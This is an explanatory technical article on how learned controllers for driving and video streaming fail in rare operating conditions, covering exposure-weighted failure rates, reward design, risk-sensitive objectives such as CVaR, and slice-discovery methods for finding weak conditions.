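# Testing learned controllers on rare and under-represented conditions

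## How can a controller with a good average fail on rare conditions?

A learned controller is a program that repeatedly chooses actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel or how fast to send data, using a rule learned in training rather than written by an engineer. Engineers train such controllers to drive cars, choose the quality of streamed video and assign jobs to servers. The controllers tend to do best in the conditions that are most common in their training data. In other conditions, such as a flooded road or a slow mobile link, a controller with an excellent average score can fail badly. Finding and measuring those failures requires methods from software reliability, statistics and machine learning.

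Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. At each step, the controller observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, the surroundings change, and the controller receives a numerical score called the *reward*. The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions, and here it means the same as "learned controller". The *return* is the total reward over one episode, such as a trip or a video session, and training usually raises the average return. Other controllers learn by imitating an expert's recorded actions.

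*Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical network case. A streaming service cuts a video into short chunks and encodes each at several bitrates. The controller picks the next chunk's bitrate without knowing how much the viewer's link can carry. The reward goes up with picture quality and down with stalls and jumps in quality. Training replays *traces*, recordings of how real links behaved over time. In a driving example, a car has to merge onto a priority road while another car approaches on it. Several times a second, the controller decides whether to wait or go.

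A test also needs a definition of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats a failure as a sequence of states that violates a stated safety property, such as never touching another vehicle. For video, a tester might count every session with a stall as a failure. The definition matters because a test that counts only collisions would pass a car that drives badly in other ways, such as giving way at every empty junction.

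A *condition* is any operating circumstance that a tester can describe, and a *slice* is the set of test cases that share one or more conditions. The *exposure* of a slice is its share of real operation. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. Rare conditions are a problem when they fall inside the ODD, because the makers have promised that the system will handle them.

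In a *closed-loop* test, the controller's actions change what it encounters next, as they do on the road. An *open-loop* test scores the controller's proposed actions against a recording, which those actions cannot change.

### Four meanings of "rare"

Driving engineers like to speak of the "long tail". Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complain that the phrase has no clear definition, and they have a point. When people call a condition rare they may mean that the controller seldom meets it in operation, that the training data hold few examples of it, that the training data hold none, or that it is intrinsically hard, so that the available observations do not settle the right action however long the training goes on. (Crashes are rare too, but a crash is an outcome. A perfectly common condition can produce rare crashes.)

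When a controller is trained on random samples of data logged in service, conditions that are rare in use are about equally rare in training. For example, Patel and colleagues report that slow links made up less than 20% of the traces collected over eight months on Puffer, a live-streaming research platform. By a stricter definition, less than 6.5% of the traces from April and May 2021 had an average throughput below the average bitrate of the highest-quality video.

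Drivers pass work zones all the time, but the instrumented fleets that collect driving data work in only a few cities and record few examples. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 2,201 work-zone scenes from dashcam videos and used them to test planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, in closed loop. The planners received a full description of their surroundings, so they did not have to recognise anything. Three learned planners, all trained on a million scenarios from ordinary fleet driving, scored between 17.7 and 32.7 out of 100, while a planner built from hand-written rules scored 53.0. A good path existed in every scene, because the study kept only scenes in which a replay of the human driver's own path scored over 90. When the weakest planner was trained on work zones from all 17 cities, it caught up with the next-weakest but remained far behind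 the rule-based planner.

A condition can be common in operation even if it never appeared in training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to play *Super Mario Bros.* by copying a near-optimal planning program. The planning program always jumped well before an obstacle, so no demonstration showed Mario standing right up against one. The learned controller often moved him into that position and got stuck. The position wasn't hard, and later versions of the controller learned to get free once the training set included the planning program's actions in such spots.

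The clearest account of hardness comes from research on perception, which supplies a driving controller with its observations. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) study software that finds objects in laser scans (LiDAR). They call errors "rare" when they come from a lack of training data, which more data can fix, and "hard" when they come from ambiguity in the scan itself, which more data cannot resolve. For example, an oddly shaped truck is rare, while a distant car behind a hedge is hard even though such cars are common. Picking out rare objects for human labelling improved detection of rare objects by about 31% over their baseline, which is decent evidence that the distinction is useful in practice.

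However, how hard a case is depends on the sensor. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) reports that even people cannot recognise certain small objects, such as strollers, in LiDAR data, but that adding camera images significantly improved the detection of rare classes. So a case described as "intrinsically hard" should be understood as hard given the available observations.

### The arithmetic of the average

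Whatever makes a controller weak in a slice, low exposure is what keeps the weakness out of the average. Software engineers have long had a formula for this. As Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets it out, the probability of failure is a sum over everything that users may ask of a program, with each demand weighted by how often it occurs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups the demands into separate subdomains, each with its own probability, and those correspond to slices. With K slices, the overall failure rate F is

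F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + p_K f_K

where p is the exposure of a slice and f is its *slice failure rate*, the probability of failure given that the slice's condition holds. The slices must not overlap and must together cover all of operation. "Night" and "rain" will not do, because some nights are wet; "dry day", "wet day", "dry night" and "wet night" will.

Suppose a controller's operation has only two slices. Ordinary conditions make up 99% of operation, and the controller fails in one of every 1,000 runs under them. A rare condition makes up the other 1%, and the controller fails in one of every 10 runs under it.

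| Slice | Exposure | Slice failure rate | Contribution to F | Expected failures in 1,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.99 |
| Rare | 1% | 10% | 0.100% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | – | 0.199% | 1.99 |

The controller succeeds in 99.8% of its runs, but half of its failures occur in a rare condition that makes up 1% of its operation. It is therefore about a hundred times as likely to fail in that condition as in the other 99%.

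A random test may well miss this. Among 1,000 runs drawn as they occur in operation, about ten will fall in the rare condition. The chance that any given run is both rare and a failure is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, so the chance of 1,000 runs without a single rare failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, which is 37%. More than one testing team in three would come home with nothing to report about the rare condition. (A team can of course draw more rare runs on purpose, provided that it weights them back down to 1% when it estimates F.)

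Ranking controllers by average failure rate can also lead a team to ship the wrong one. Suppose a second controller fails once in 2,000 ordinary runs but in 14% of the rare ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.1895%, slightly lower than the first controller's, so the team would choose it.

F also depends on how the controller is used. Zhao stresses that two users of the same program can have different failure rates because they use it differently. If the first controller is moved to a place where the rare condition makes up 5% of operation, its overall failure rate triples to 0.595% with no change in the software. There is good reason to report the slice failure rates separately, because they stay the same, at least if each slice contains the same mix of situations in both places.

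### Failure regimes

A slice failure rate of 10% doesn't show where in the slice the failures occur. They might be isolated and spread thinly over the slice, so that a second run under nearly the same conditions would usually succeed. Or the controller might handle nine tenths of the slice without trouble and fail almost every time in the remaining tenth. A connected region of conditions where the controller fails systematically is a *failure regime*. Inside it, repeating the run or changing the conditions slightly produces the same failure.

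The same overall failure rate can mean different risks for different drivers. If a car handles shallow water but always fails in deep water, it will fail a driver whose street floods deeply every time it floods, so the 10% rate doesn't describe his risk.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, come close to mapping such regions. They tested eight open autopilots, four modular and four trained end to end, in simulated merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. For a given starting speed and position of the tested car, they varied the distances of two other vehicles, one arriving at the speed limit and one stationary beyond the point of conflict. The car has to wait when both distances are short and can safely go when both are long enough.

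Many failures occurred near the boundary between waiting and going, where the autopilot often overestimated its ability to get across first. All eight autopilots failed this way in some merges, and seven did so in 47.5% to 71.5% of the test cases at intersections with yield signs. Li and colleagues chose critical cases, so these percentages don't measure how often the autopilots would fail on the road, but they are far too high for the failures to be isolated accidents. Some autopilots failed throughout an entire traffic pattern. The Autoware autopilot failed to make the lane change from any of the four starting states, and the LGSVL autopilot failed on safety at intersections with traffic lights from all four, whatever the distances of the other vehicles.

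A learned controller can pass the hardest case that a car can physically manage and still fail easier ones, so testing only the hardest case doesn't reliably find the edge of a regime. All four end-to-end autopilots failed some cases that were easier than cases they had passed, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the scenario types affected. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo did so, in lane changes. Irrelevant details could also change a controller's decision. LMDrive, one of the end-to-end autopilots, merged successfully ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second car behind the first, 45 metres from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

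Regimes also affect how testers should count failures, because a search that finds 500 collisions may have found one regime 500 times. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, therefore groups similar failure traces into failure modes, so that two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets need not count as two discoveries. The number of modes doesn't measure risk either, because risk depends on how often operation enters each regime. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

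### How a controller carries itself into a regime

A controller can encounter rare conditions because the world changes, as when a road floods. If the controller takes a sequence of actions, its earlier actions can also lead it into such conditions.

Ross and colleagues analyze how errors compound in a controller trained by imitation. Suppose the controller errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visited. If errors did not affect later states, it would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. But a first mistake at step t can put the controller in states that no demonstration covered, where it may keep erring for the remaining T − t steps. Adding this up over every possible time of the first mistake gives a total that grows with the square of T, and they cite a bound of T²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 decisions, Tε is 0.1 mistakes and T²ε is 10.

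This quadratic growth is a worst case, and how close a real controller comes to it depends largely on whether it can recover from mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions, because the learner doesn't know what the expert would do in states it has never seen. Ross and colleagues show that mistakes grow only in proportion to T if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake and the controller has learned to act well in the states its own actions lead to. For example, a car can correct a slight drift in its lane, but it may have no safe action left once it has pulled out in front of a truck.

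More data of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps driven by a human expert did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not teach the controller to recover from its mistakes.

Reinforcement learning is better suited here because the controller trains in states that its own actions produce, but it trains only on the traces replayed during training. A video controller that selects too high a bitrate just as the link slows down will drain its buffer of downloaded video. It then has to make the next choice with a nearly empty buffer on a slow link, and it will have had little training on that combination if slow links were scarce in the traces.

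An open-loop test cannot show any of this. It would have scored the Mario controller only at positions the planning program had passed through, and none of those were against a wall.

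## Why does training neglect rare conditions?

Averaging hides a rare weakness in training just as it does in a test score. Training adjusts the controller to raise its average return, and a condition that holds in 0.1% of episodes supplies only 0.1% of the terms in that average. Rarity also means that most batches of training episodes don't contain the condition at all. Two other possible causes, less related to rarity, are a reward that penalizes failure too little and a controller that cannot observe whether the condition holds.

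### A small weight in the average

Take a controller with two actions. The slow action earns 0 in every episode. The fast action earns 1 in ordinary episodes and loses 100 in a rare condition, which holds in one episode in 1,000. The controller cannot observe beforehand whether the condition holds. The expected return of the fast action is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899

Since 0.899 is more than 0, the best policy under this reward is always to act fast, even though that policy fails every time the condition holds. More data would not change this, and a better algorithm would only find the same policy sooner. This is a fault only if 100 is the wrong penalty for a failure. Neglecting the condition may be sensible if a failure means that a video stalls for a few seconds, but if it means that a car hits a pedestrian, the reward is wrong because the penalty is too small.

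The two actions break even at a loss of 999. If the loss is 2,000, the expected return of the fast action is 0.999 − 2, or about −1, so the rare condition has enough weight in the average to make the slow action better. Training can still go wrong because the algorithm never has the true average.

### Too few samples

A *policy-gradient* method runs a batch of episodes with the current controller and uses them to estimate the *gradient*, the direction of change in the controller's parameters that raises the average return fastest. It then changes the parameters slightly in that direction and runs a new batch.

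Suppose a batch holds 256 episodes of the fast action. The chance that none of them contains the rare condition is 0.999 to the power of 256, or 77%. In such a batch, the fast action earns 1 in every episode and looks better than the slow one. A batch with exactly one rare episode averages −6.8, which strongly favours the slow action. The estimates are correct on average, so an algorithm that took steps in proportion to them could still learn to act slowly, given enough batches. But many algorithms limit how far a single update can move the controller. If every update moves it about equally far, the controller drifts towards the fast action, because about 77% of the updates push it that way.

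Bigger batches help, but even with 10,000 episodes per batch, about 3% of batches contain too few rare episodes to show that the fast action is worse.

Liu and Feng give a general argument of this kind, which they call the "curse of rarity". Let X be the contribution of one training sample to the gradient, treated as a single number, and let μ be its mean. A small share ρ of the samples is critical, such as crashes and near misses, and the rest are ordinary. Liu and Feng assume that the contributions of the ordinary samples average out to zero. One could then set all of those contributions to zero without changing the mean. The variance per sample would be

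- with all samples: σ₁² = E[X²] − μ²
- with critical samples only: σ₂² = E[X²·B] − μ²

where B is 1 for a critical sample and 0 for an ordinary one. The second variance can't be larger than the first. To find out how much smaller it is, Liu and Feng assume that the size of X has nothing to do with whether the sample is critical, so that E[X²·B] = ρE[X²]. It follows that

σ₂² = ρE[X²] − μ² ≤ ρE[X²] − ρμ² = ρσ₁²

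The variance with all samples is therefore at least 1/ρ times the variance with only critical samples. If one sample in a million is critical, including ordinary driving multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least a million without changing its average.

The argument depends mostly on the independence assumption, which looks doubtful. It requires the gradient from a crash to be typically about as large as the gradient from a second of uneventful cruising. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the beginning of training, when the network's parameters are random and its gradients are noisy everywhere. But an untrained controller still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving, so the gradients from ordinary driving are least likely to average out to zero at that stage, as the argument also assumes they do. Later in training, the zero-average assumption becomes more plausible but independence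 becomes less so, because the controller has mastered ordinary driving and a crash now produces an unusually large gradient.

The formula is easy to rework without independence. If the typical gradient in critical samples is r times as large as in ordinary ones, the ratio of the two variances is about 1 + (1 − ρ)/(ρr²). For a condition that supplies one sample in 1,000, this gives:

| Typical gradient in critical samples, relative to ordinary ones | Variance with all samples ÷ variance with critical samples only |
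|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 |
| 10 times as large | 11 |
| 100 times as large | 1.1 |

The factor of 1/ρ is better read as a special case than as a general rule, because discarding ordinary samples barely helps when crashes produce much larger gradients than ordinary driving.

Rare events remain hard to learn from even then, as a bound from research on language models makes clear. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, consider a reward that is zero unless a certain event occurs, such as a correct answer to a puzzle. Let ε be the probability of the event and Z the contribution of one episode to the gradient in some chosen direction. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the size of the mean of Z divided by the square root of the mean of Z². Because Z is zero whenever the event doesn't occur, both means are ε times their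 values within the event, so

signal-to-noise ratio = √ε × |E[Z | event]| / √E[Z² | event] ≤ √ε

The last step holds because the size of a mean never exceeds the root mean square. For an event with probability 0.001, the ratio is at most 0.032. Song and colleagues conclude that an algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε episodes, about 1,000 here, just to determine reliably whether a parameter should go up or down.

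The proof doesn't require Liu and Feng's independence assumption. Ordinary samples contribute zero, so discarding them would not help, and the whole difficulty comes from the small number of rare events. The bound assumes that ordinary episodes earn nothing, but in the fast-action example they earn 1, which adds a clear signal in favour of the wrong action. The bound also describes the start of training, while episodes still come from the initial policy. A language model that begins to solve puzzles will soon solve more of them, so ε rises and the problem eases. Learning doesn't raise ε for a car in floods, because handling floods better doesn't make the car meet more of them.

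### Experiments with significant rare events

*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019) studies *significant rare events*, which are conditions that have a low probability but change the return so much that they matter for the average. Neglecting such a condition is a mistake even when the goal is to maximise average return, as in the example with a loss of 2,000.

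One of their tasks uses a simulated four-legged robot that gets more reward for moving faster. Any speed above 2, however, carries a 5% chance of damage, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode. With ordinary training, the robot's expected return dropped after about 750 updates because it had learned to run faster than 2. Paul and colleagues explain that damage occurred too seldom in the samples for the algorithm to learn that higher speeds give less reward on average. This is almost exactly the fast-action example, and it happened even though a 5% chance is not very rare.

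In another task, a simulated running robot had a target speed of 2 in 98% of episodes. In the other 2%, the target was 4, and reaching it brought a large bonus. Ordinary training produced a policy that ignored the bonus. So did OFFER, an earlier method that reduces the variance of the gradient by changing how often each condition occurs in training. This result, though from only one task, suggests that reducing variance isn't enough by itself. A third method included both target speeds in every gradient estimate and weighted each by its true probability, so the rare one was never left out by chance. It did better than ordinary training but much worse than the method that Paul and colleagues propose.

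Fingerprint Policy Optimisation also changes how often the simulator produces each condition, but it chooses the frequencies differently. Before each update, a statistical model takes a short numerical summary of the current policy (the "fingerprint") and predicts which frequencies will lead to the best next policy. That policy's score still weights each condition by its true probability. In training, the method raised the chance of damage to the four-legged robot from 5% to around 50%, and the share of the runner's episodes with the fast target from 2% to between 50% and 60%. It learned good policies in both tasks.

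Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the controller the rare condition more often. When Paul and colleagues fixed the chance of damage at a value between 30% and 70%, training was slower at first but ended with policies about as good. Developers of network controllers do something similar when they rebalance their training traces. However, sampling the rare condition more often also changes what the controller learns to optimise, unless the algorithm weights the rare episodes back down. If the rare condition made up half of all training episodes in the original example, with its loss of 100, the fast action would average −49.5 and the controller would learn to act slowly, even though it should act fast under the true frequencies.

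*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2021) compares PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with CMA-ES, an *evolution strategy*, to test whether a method without gradients would work better. An evolution strategy generates a set of slightly different controllers, scores each on whole episodes, and generates the next set around the best ones. In the task, an agent meets a series of potential partners and decides how much to invest and whose offer to accept. Only a fraction p of the partners will ever cooperate. The episode ends with the first agreement, and the best possible payoff is 50.

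With p = 1, all the methods did about equally well, with median scores between 45.6 and 47.6 when the researchers retested the best policies. With p = 0.1, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO fell to 35.7 with a large neural network and 24.9 with a small one. Many of the small networks had learned to accept any partner. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that evolution strategies are "invariant" to rarity, whereas policy gradients do worse because most time steps bring no reward and so provide little information.

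The design of the experiment favours CMA-ES, though. As cooperative partners became rarer, Ecoffet and colleagues lengthened the episodes in proportion, so a full-length episode always offered about 100 of them. CMA-ES scores whole episodes, so it had as many opportunities to learn from as before, while PPO learned from batches of 4,000 time steps that now held only a tenth as many. Longer episodes don't help if a condition affects entire episodes, as a flooded road affects an entire trip. CMA-ES tested 14 candidates on one episode each before generating the next set, so a condition that holds in one episode in 1,000 would be absent from the tests of nearly 99% of those sets.

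### Failures priced too low

A controller may neglect a condition because its designers underestimated how bad a failure would be. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking for this by finding the crash rate at which the reward makes driving exactly as good as a safe alternative, such as not driving. A controller trained on that reward would drive at any lower crash rate rather than take the safe alternative. None of the nine published driving rewards checked this way required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

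The reward weights in a later paper, *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024), show how this happens. The paper sets a penalty of 5 for a collision and a reward of 10 for reaching the destination. Suppose that every trip ends in one or the other and that staying parked earns 0. Driving then has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as fewer than two-thirds of trips end in a crash. (The paper also rewards progress and speed, which would raise this threshold.) For driving to have the higher expected reward only when fewer than one trip in a million ends in a crash, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

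Knox and colleagues warn that if designers set the crash penalty too high, the car may learn that the best policy is not to move. A heavy penalty also makes the gradient noisier, because the few crashes dominate the batches they appear in.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that some driving rewards give the same penalty for a minor bump at low speed as for hitting pedestrians at high speed. If severe crashes happen mainly in an unusual condition, such a reward penalizes failures in that condition too lightly. Some rewards also score a near miss the same as a safe pass. This discards useful data, because near misses are more common than crashes, and Liu and Feng argue that training needs both.

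Designers often add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. Rewards that suit ordinary conditions may encourage the wrong behaviour in rare ones. For example, one published reward penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

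Even a well-chosen penalty can shrink before it reaches the learning algorithm, because programmers often rescale rewards to keep training stable. The simplest method is *clipping*, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. If the range runs from −1 to 1, the loss of 2,000 becomes a loss of 1. This raises the expected return of the fast action from −1 to 0.998, which makes a bad action look good to the learning algorithm.

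*Normalisation* subtracts the average from each return and divides the result by the standard deviation. Using a fixed standard deviation leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but recalculating it for each batch can distort training. Suppose a batch has 128 fast episodes and 128 slow ones. If no rare episode occurs, as in 88% of such batches, the fast and slow returns of 1 and 0 become +1 and −1, and the fast episodes add up to +128. If one rare episode occurs, the loss of 2,000 raises the standard deviation to about 125. The failed episode then counts as −16, the other fast episodes together count as about +8.5, and the total for the fast action is only −7.5. The push towards the fast action in a common batch is therefore about 17 times as strong as the push away from it in a batch with one failure, so training on average moves towards an action that loses money. Raising the penalty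 to 2 million would hardly help, because the standard deviation would rise with it.

### Conditions that the controller cannot observe

In the fast-action example, the controller has to pick one action for all episodes because it cannot observe the rare condition. If it could, it could act slowly there and fast everywhere else, for an average return of 0.999. When conditions are hidden, the controller has to compromise, normally in favour of the common case. In their experiments, Paul and colleagues never give the policy the variable that sets the condition. They give the example of a robot whose position estimate is wrong, so that it is much closer to an obstacle than the estimate implies.

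The best action depends on the probability of the condition given what the controller observes. With a loss of 100, the controller should act slowly whenever that probability exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. Even a poor warning signal can raise the probability above this threshold. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm in 90% of rare episodes and 1% of ordinary ones. The condition holds in only about 8% of the episodes with an alarm, but that is still above the threshold, so the controller should act slowly in all of them. Its average return rises from 0.899 to 0.979, and it fails in only a tenth of the rare episodes.

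A better sensor may help more than a better training method, and so may a longer memory if the condition shows only over time. A video controller, for example, can estimate a link's capacity from how long the last few chunks took to arrive. Such an estimate is useful only if the controller learns to act on it, which requires enough training samples of the condition and an appropriate penalty for failures.

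### Training for the worst outcomes

Instead of raising the penalty for a failure, one can replace the average with an objective that looks only at bad outcomes. The most cautious choice is the *worst-case objective*, which picks the policy π with the best result in its worst condition:

maximise over π: min over conditions k of E[G | k]

where G is the return. Exposure doesn't enter into this formula, so a condition that occurs once in a billion episodes counts for as much as one that occurs daily. The result also depends heavily on which conditions the designers put on the list.

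*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is a compromise that comes from finance. It is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give two equivalent forms for it when returns vary continuously:

CVaR_α = E[G | G ≤ q_α] = max over y of { y − E[max(y − G, 0)] / α }

where q_α is the *α-quantile*, the return that the worst share α of episodes do not exceed. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. If many episodes have exactly the same return, as in the fast-action example, only the second form is reliable. It amounts to counting just enough of the tied episodes to make up the share α.

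With a loss of 100 and α = 1%, a tenth of the worst episodes of the fast action are failures and the rest earn 1. The CVaR is therefore 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1. The three objectives rate the possible policies as follows:

| Policy | Average return | CVaR at 1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.899 | −9.1 | −100 |
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow only in the rare condition | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0 |

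If the controller cannot observe the condition, both cautious objectives lead to the slow action, which lowers the average by 0.899 per episode. If it can observe the condition, caution need not lower the average. The worst-case objective depends only on the minimum, so it gives no reason to prefer the third policy to always acting slowly. CVaR does distinguish them, but with α above about 10%, maximising it leads to the fast action again. A designer can also maximise a weighted sum of the average and CVaR, which makes the trade-off explicit. In this example, a weight of 9% on CVaR is enough to switch a controller that can't observe the condition from fast to slow.

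The standard way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α, and calculate the gradient from those alone. Luo and Delage point out that this wastes most of the data and that the controller learns nothing from the episodes that went well, a problem earlier researchers named "blindness to success". They also note that if the worst episodes in a batch all have the same return, the gradient is zero and the controller doesn't change.

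CVaR gives a rare failure more weight, but it does not make the failure occur more often in training. Paul and colleagues make this objection to EPOpt, a method that trains on the worst episodes of each batch. On the four-legged robot, EPOpt failed in the same way as ordinary training. On the runner, where the rare event was a bonus, they trained it on the best episodes instead, and it needed about five times as many samples as their own method. The comparison is a little unfair because EPOpt aims at a different objective, but the objection about sampling still holds. Luo and Delage mention an earlier remedy that does sample risky conditions more often, but it requires at least partial control over the randomness of the environment, which is possible in a simulator but not on a public road.

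Work from 2026 has concentrated on learning more from the available samples. Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles from 0 to α to add a second term to the objective. This term has the same value but works with the quantiles directly, so the algorithm can learn from every episode, including the good ones. They report that this substantially improves on the standard method and consistently beats other existing methods in test problems where they can check whether a policy avoids risk. Wang (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, adapts CVaR to systems that run indefinitely and tests the method on machine replacement and energy storage. The method works only for problems with a finite set of states and actions, which rules out most driving tasks.

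Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, address very small values of α, where only a few observations are left to average. Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from shorter records. It fits a curve to all losses beyond a threshold and extrapolates to more extreme ones. They checked it on a problem with a known solution, then trained neural networks to hedge financial positions against rare market movements. They consider it a practical alternative when relevant observations are scarce. The method may well suit markets, where big losses resemble larger versions of moderate ones, but it suits the fast-action example badly because a hundred returns of exactly 1 provide no evidence that a loss of 100 is possible.

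There is decent evidence that the newer methods train better for the tail than the older ones, though most of it comes from small problems and finance. None of these three studies tested a driving or network controller, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to those.

CVaR also selects episodes by their return, which does not separate neglected conditions from hard ones, and better algorithms won't change this. The worst 1% of video sessions may be those with the slowest links, where every controller scores badly. Training on them would then use up effort on sessions that can't improve much, and would leave out any fixable weakness on slightly faster links.

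## How are conditions divided into slices and scored?

To tell neglected conditions from hard ones, a tester has to group test cases into slices by condition, score the controller on each slice and compare the scores with another controller's. The choice of slices matters because a weakness in a small part of a large slice won't show in that slice's score.

### Declared conditions

The simplest approach is to list the dimensions of the ODD, such as weather and road type, and make one slice for each combination of values. In *What to Test Next*, Aich, Garg and colleagues (2026) do this for vision-language models that answer questions about driving scenes but don't drive. They draw on industry standards such as ISO 34503 to define eight dimensions, including the type of question. The combinations give 3,840 slices.

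Slices made this way don't overlap, and together they cover the whole declared domain, as the formula for F requires. But there are too many of them. At 50 runs each, 3,840 slices would take 192,000 runs, and many combinations had no samples in the data that Aich and colleagues used. Someone also has to label every case, and in a rare slice the mislabelled cases can outnumber the correctly labelled ones.

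Each slice also needs an exposure. Aich and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the frequencies of the separate values, as if weather and road surface were independent. They use the result only to rank conditions for testing and don't claim that it matches real frequencies. The same approximation could make an estimate of F badly wrong. If snow falls on 2% of trips and covers the road on 2% of trips, multiplying gives 0.04% for both together, while the true figure may be close to 2%.

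### Physical thresholds

Labels such as "night" don't show how dangerous a scene was. A tester can instead define slices by measured quantities. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training method called ADV-0, does this with 500 recorded traffic scenes that its controllers had not seen in training. It defines four slices:

- *Critical time to collision*: at some moment, the car and another object were less than 0.4 seconds from colliding if both kept their speed and direction.
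- *Critical post-encroachment time*: one road user reached a spot less than 1.0 second after another had left it.
- *Hard dynamics*: a vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s², or its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeded 4 m/s³.
- *Rare cluster*: a clustering algorithm sorts the scenes into ten groups by the curvature, speed and length of the paths driven, and the two groups with the lowest density form the slice.

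Network testers use thresholds as well, as in Patel and colleagues' stricter definition of a slow link.

Thresholds are easy to apply to large archives, and they identify dangerous moments whatever the cause. However, a short time to collision depends partly on how the driver behaves. The protocol avoids this problem by selecting scenes from the recordings, so every controller faces the same ones. If a tester applied the thresholds to each controller's own runs, a cautious controller would keep its distance in most scenes, and the slice would include only its worst runs.

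The four slices can't be used in the formula for F because they cover at most 19.2% of the scenes and probably overlap, since a near collision often involves hard braking. They are also small, each containing 3.2% to 7.4% of the scenes. If those are shares of the 500, the smallest slice has 16 scenes. Another weakness is that the rare-cluster rule always returns two clusters, even if nothing in the recordings is unusual.

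### Searching for slices

Declared conditions and thresholds reveal only weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. In *slice discovery*, the tester runs the controller on many cases and records the conditions and outcome of each, and a program then searches for conditions that the failures share.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called SliceFinder. It was built for classifiers, but it works for a controller if each failure counts as a loss of 1 and each success as 0. The search goes as follows:

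1. Cut numerical features into ranges, so that each feature has a short list of values.
2. Form every slice with a single condition, such as "rain", and compare the average loss inside it with the average loss outside.
3. Keep the slices whose *effect size* is above a threshold. The effect size is √2 × (average inside − average outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).
4. Test these slices for statistical significance, largest first, with Welch's t-test, which allows for groups of unequal size and spread.
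5. Report the slices that pass. Add one more condition to each of the others and repeat, until the list is long enough.

In the running example, where the controller fails in 10% of rare runs and 0.1% of ordinary ones, the rare slice has an effect size of 0.46, which would pass the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues use in some of their experiments. But a random test of 1,000 runs has only about ten rare runs. With the expected number of failures, the t-statistic is about 1.0, below the 1.8 or so needed for significance. With 500 rare and 500 ordinary runs, the t-statistic would be 7.3.

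SliceFinder doesn't look inside a slice that it has already reported. If it reports "rain", the tester may never learn that nearly all of the failures happened on motorway ramps in the rain. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that this can hide the slices with the largest errors, and that the search doesn't guarantee finding the worst ones. Their own program gives each slice a score instead. In the notation used here, with p the slice's share of the test cases, the score is

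α × (f/F − 1) − (1 − α) × (1/p − 1)

The first term rewards a high failure rate and the second penalises a small slice, with a weight α between 0 and 1 setting the balance between them. SliceLine scores single conditions, then pairs, then larger combinations. A combination can't contain more cases or more failures than any of the broader slices it belongs to, so its score has an upper limit. If that limit is below the scores already on the list, SliceLine skips the combination and all narrower ones within it. None of the skipped combinations could have made the list, so the final list is exact.

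This score penalizes rare slices heavily. At α = 0.5 it equals half of (f/F − 1/p). A slice can't contain more failures than the whole test, so f/F is never larger than 1/p and no slice can score above zero. SliceLine discards slices that don't score above zero, so it discards every slice at α = 0.5, the default in the published algorithm. The rare slice in the running example needs an α above about two-thirds to be kept, even though its failure rate is 50 times the average. A tester looking for rare conditions should set α close to 1.

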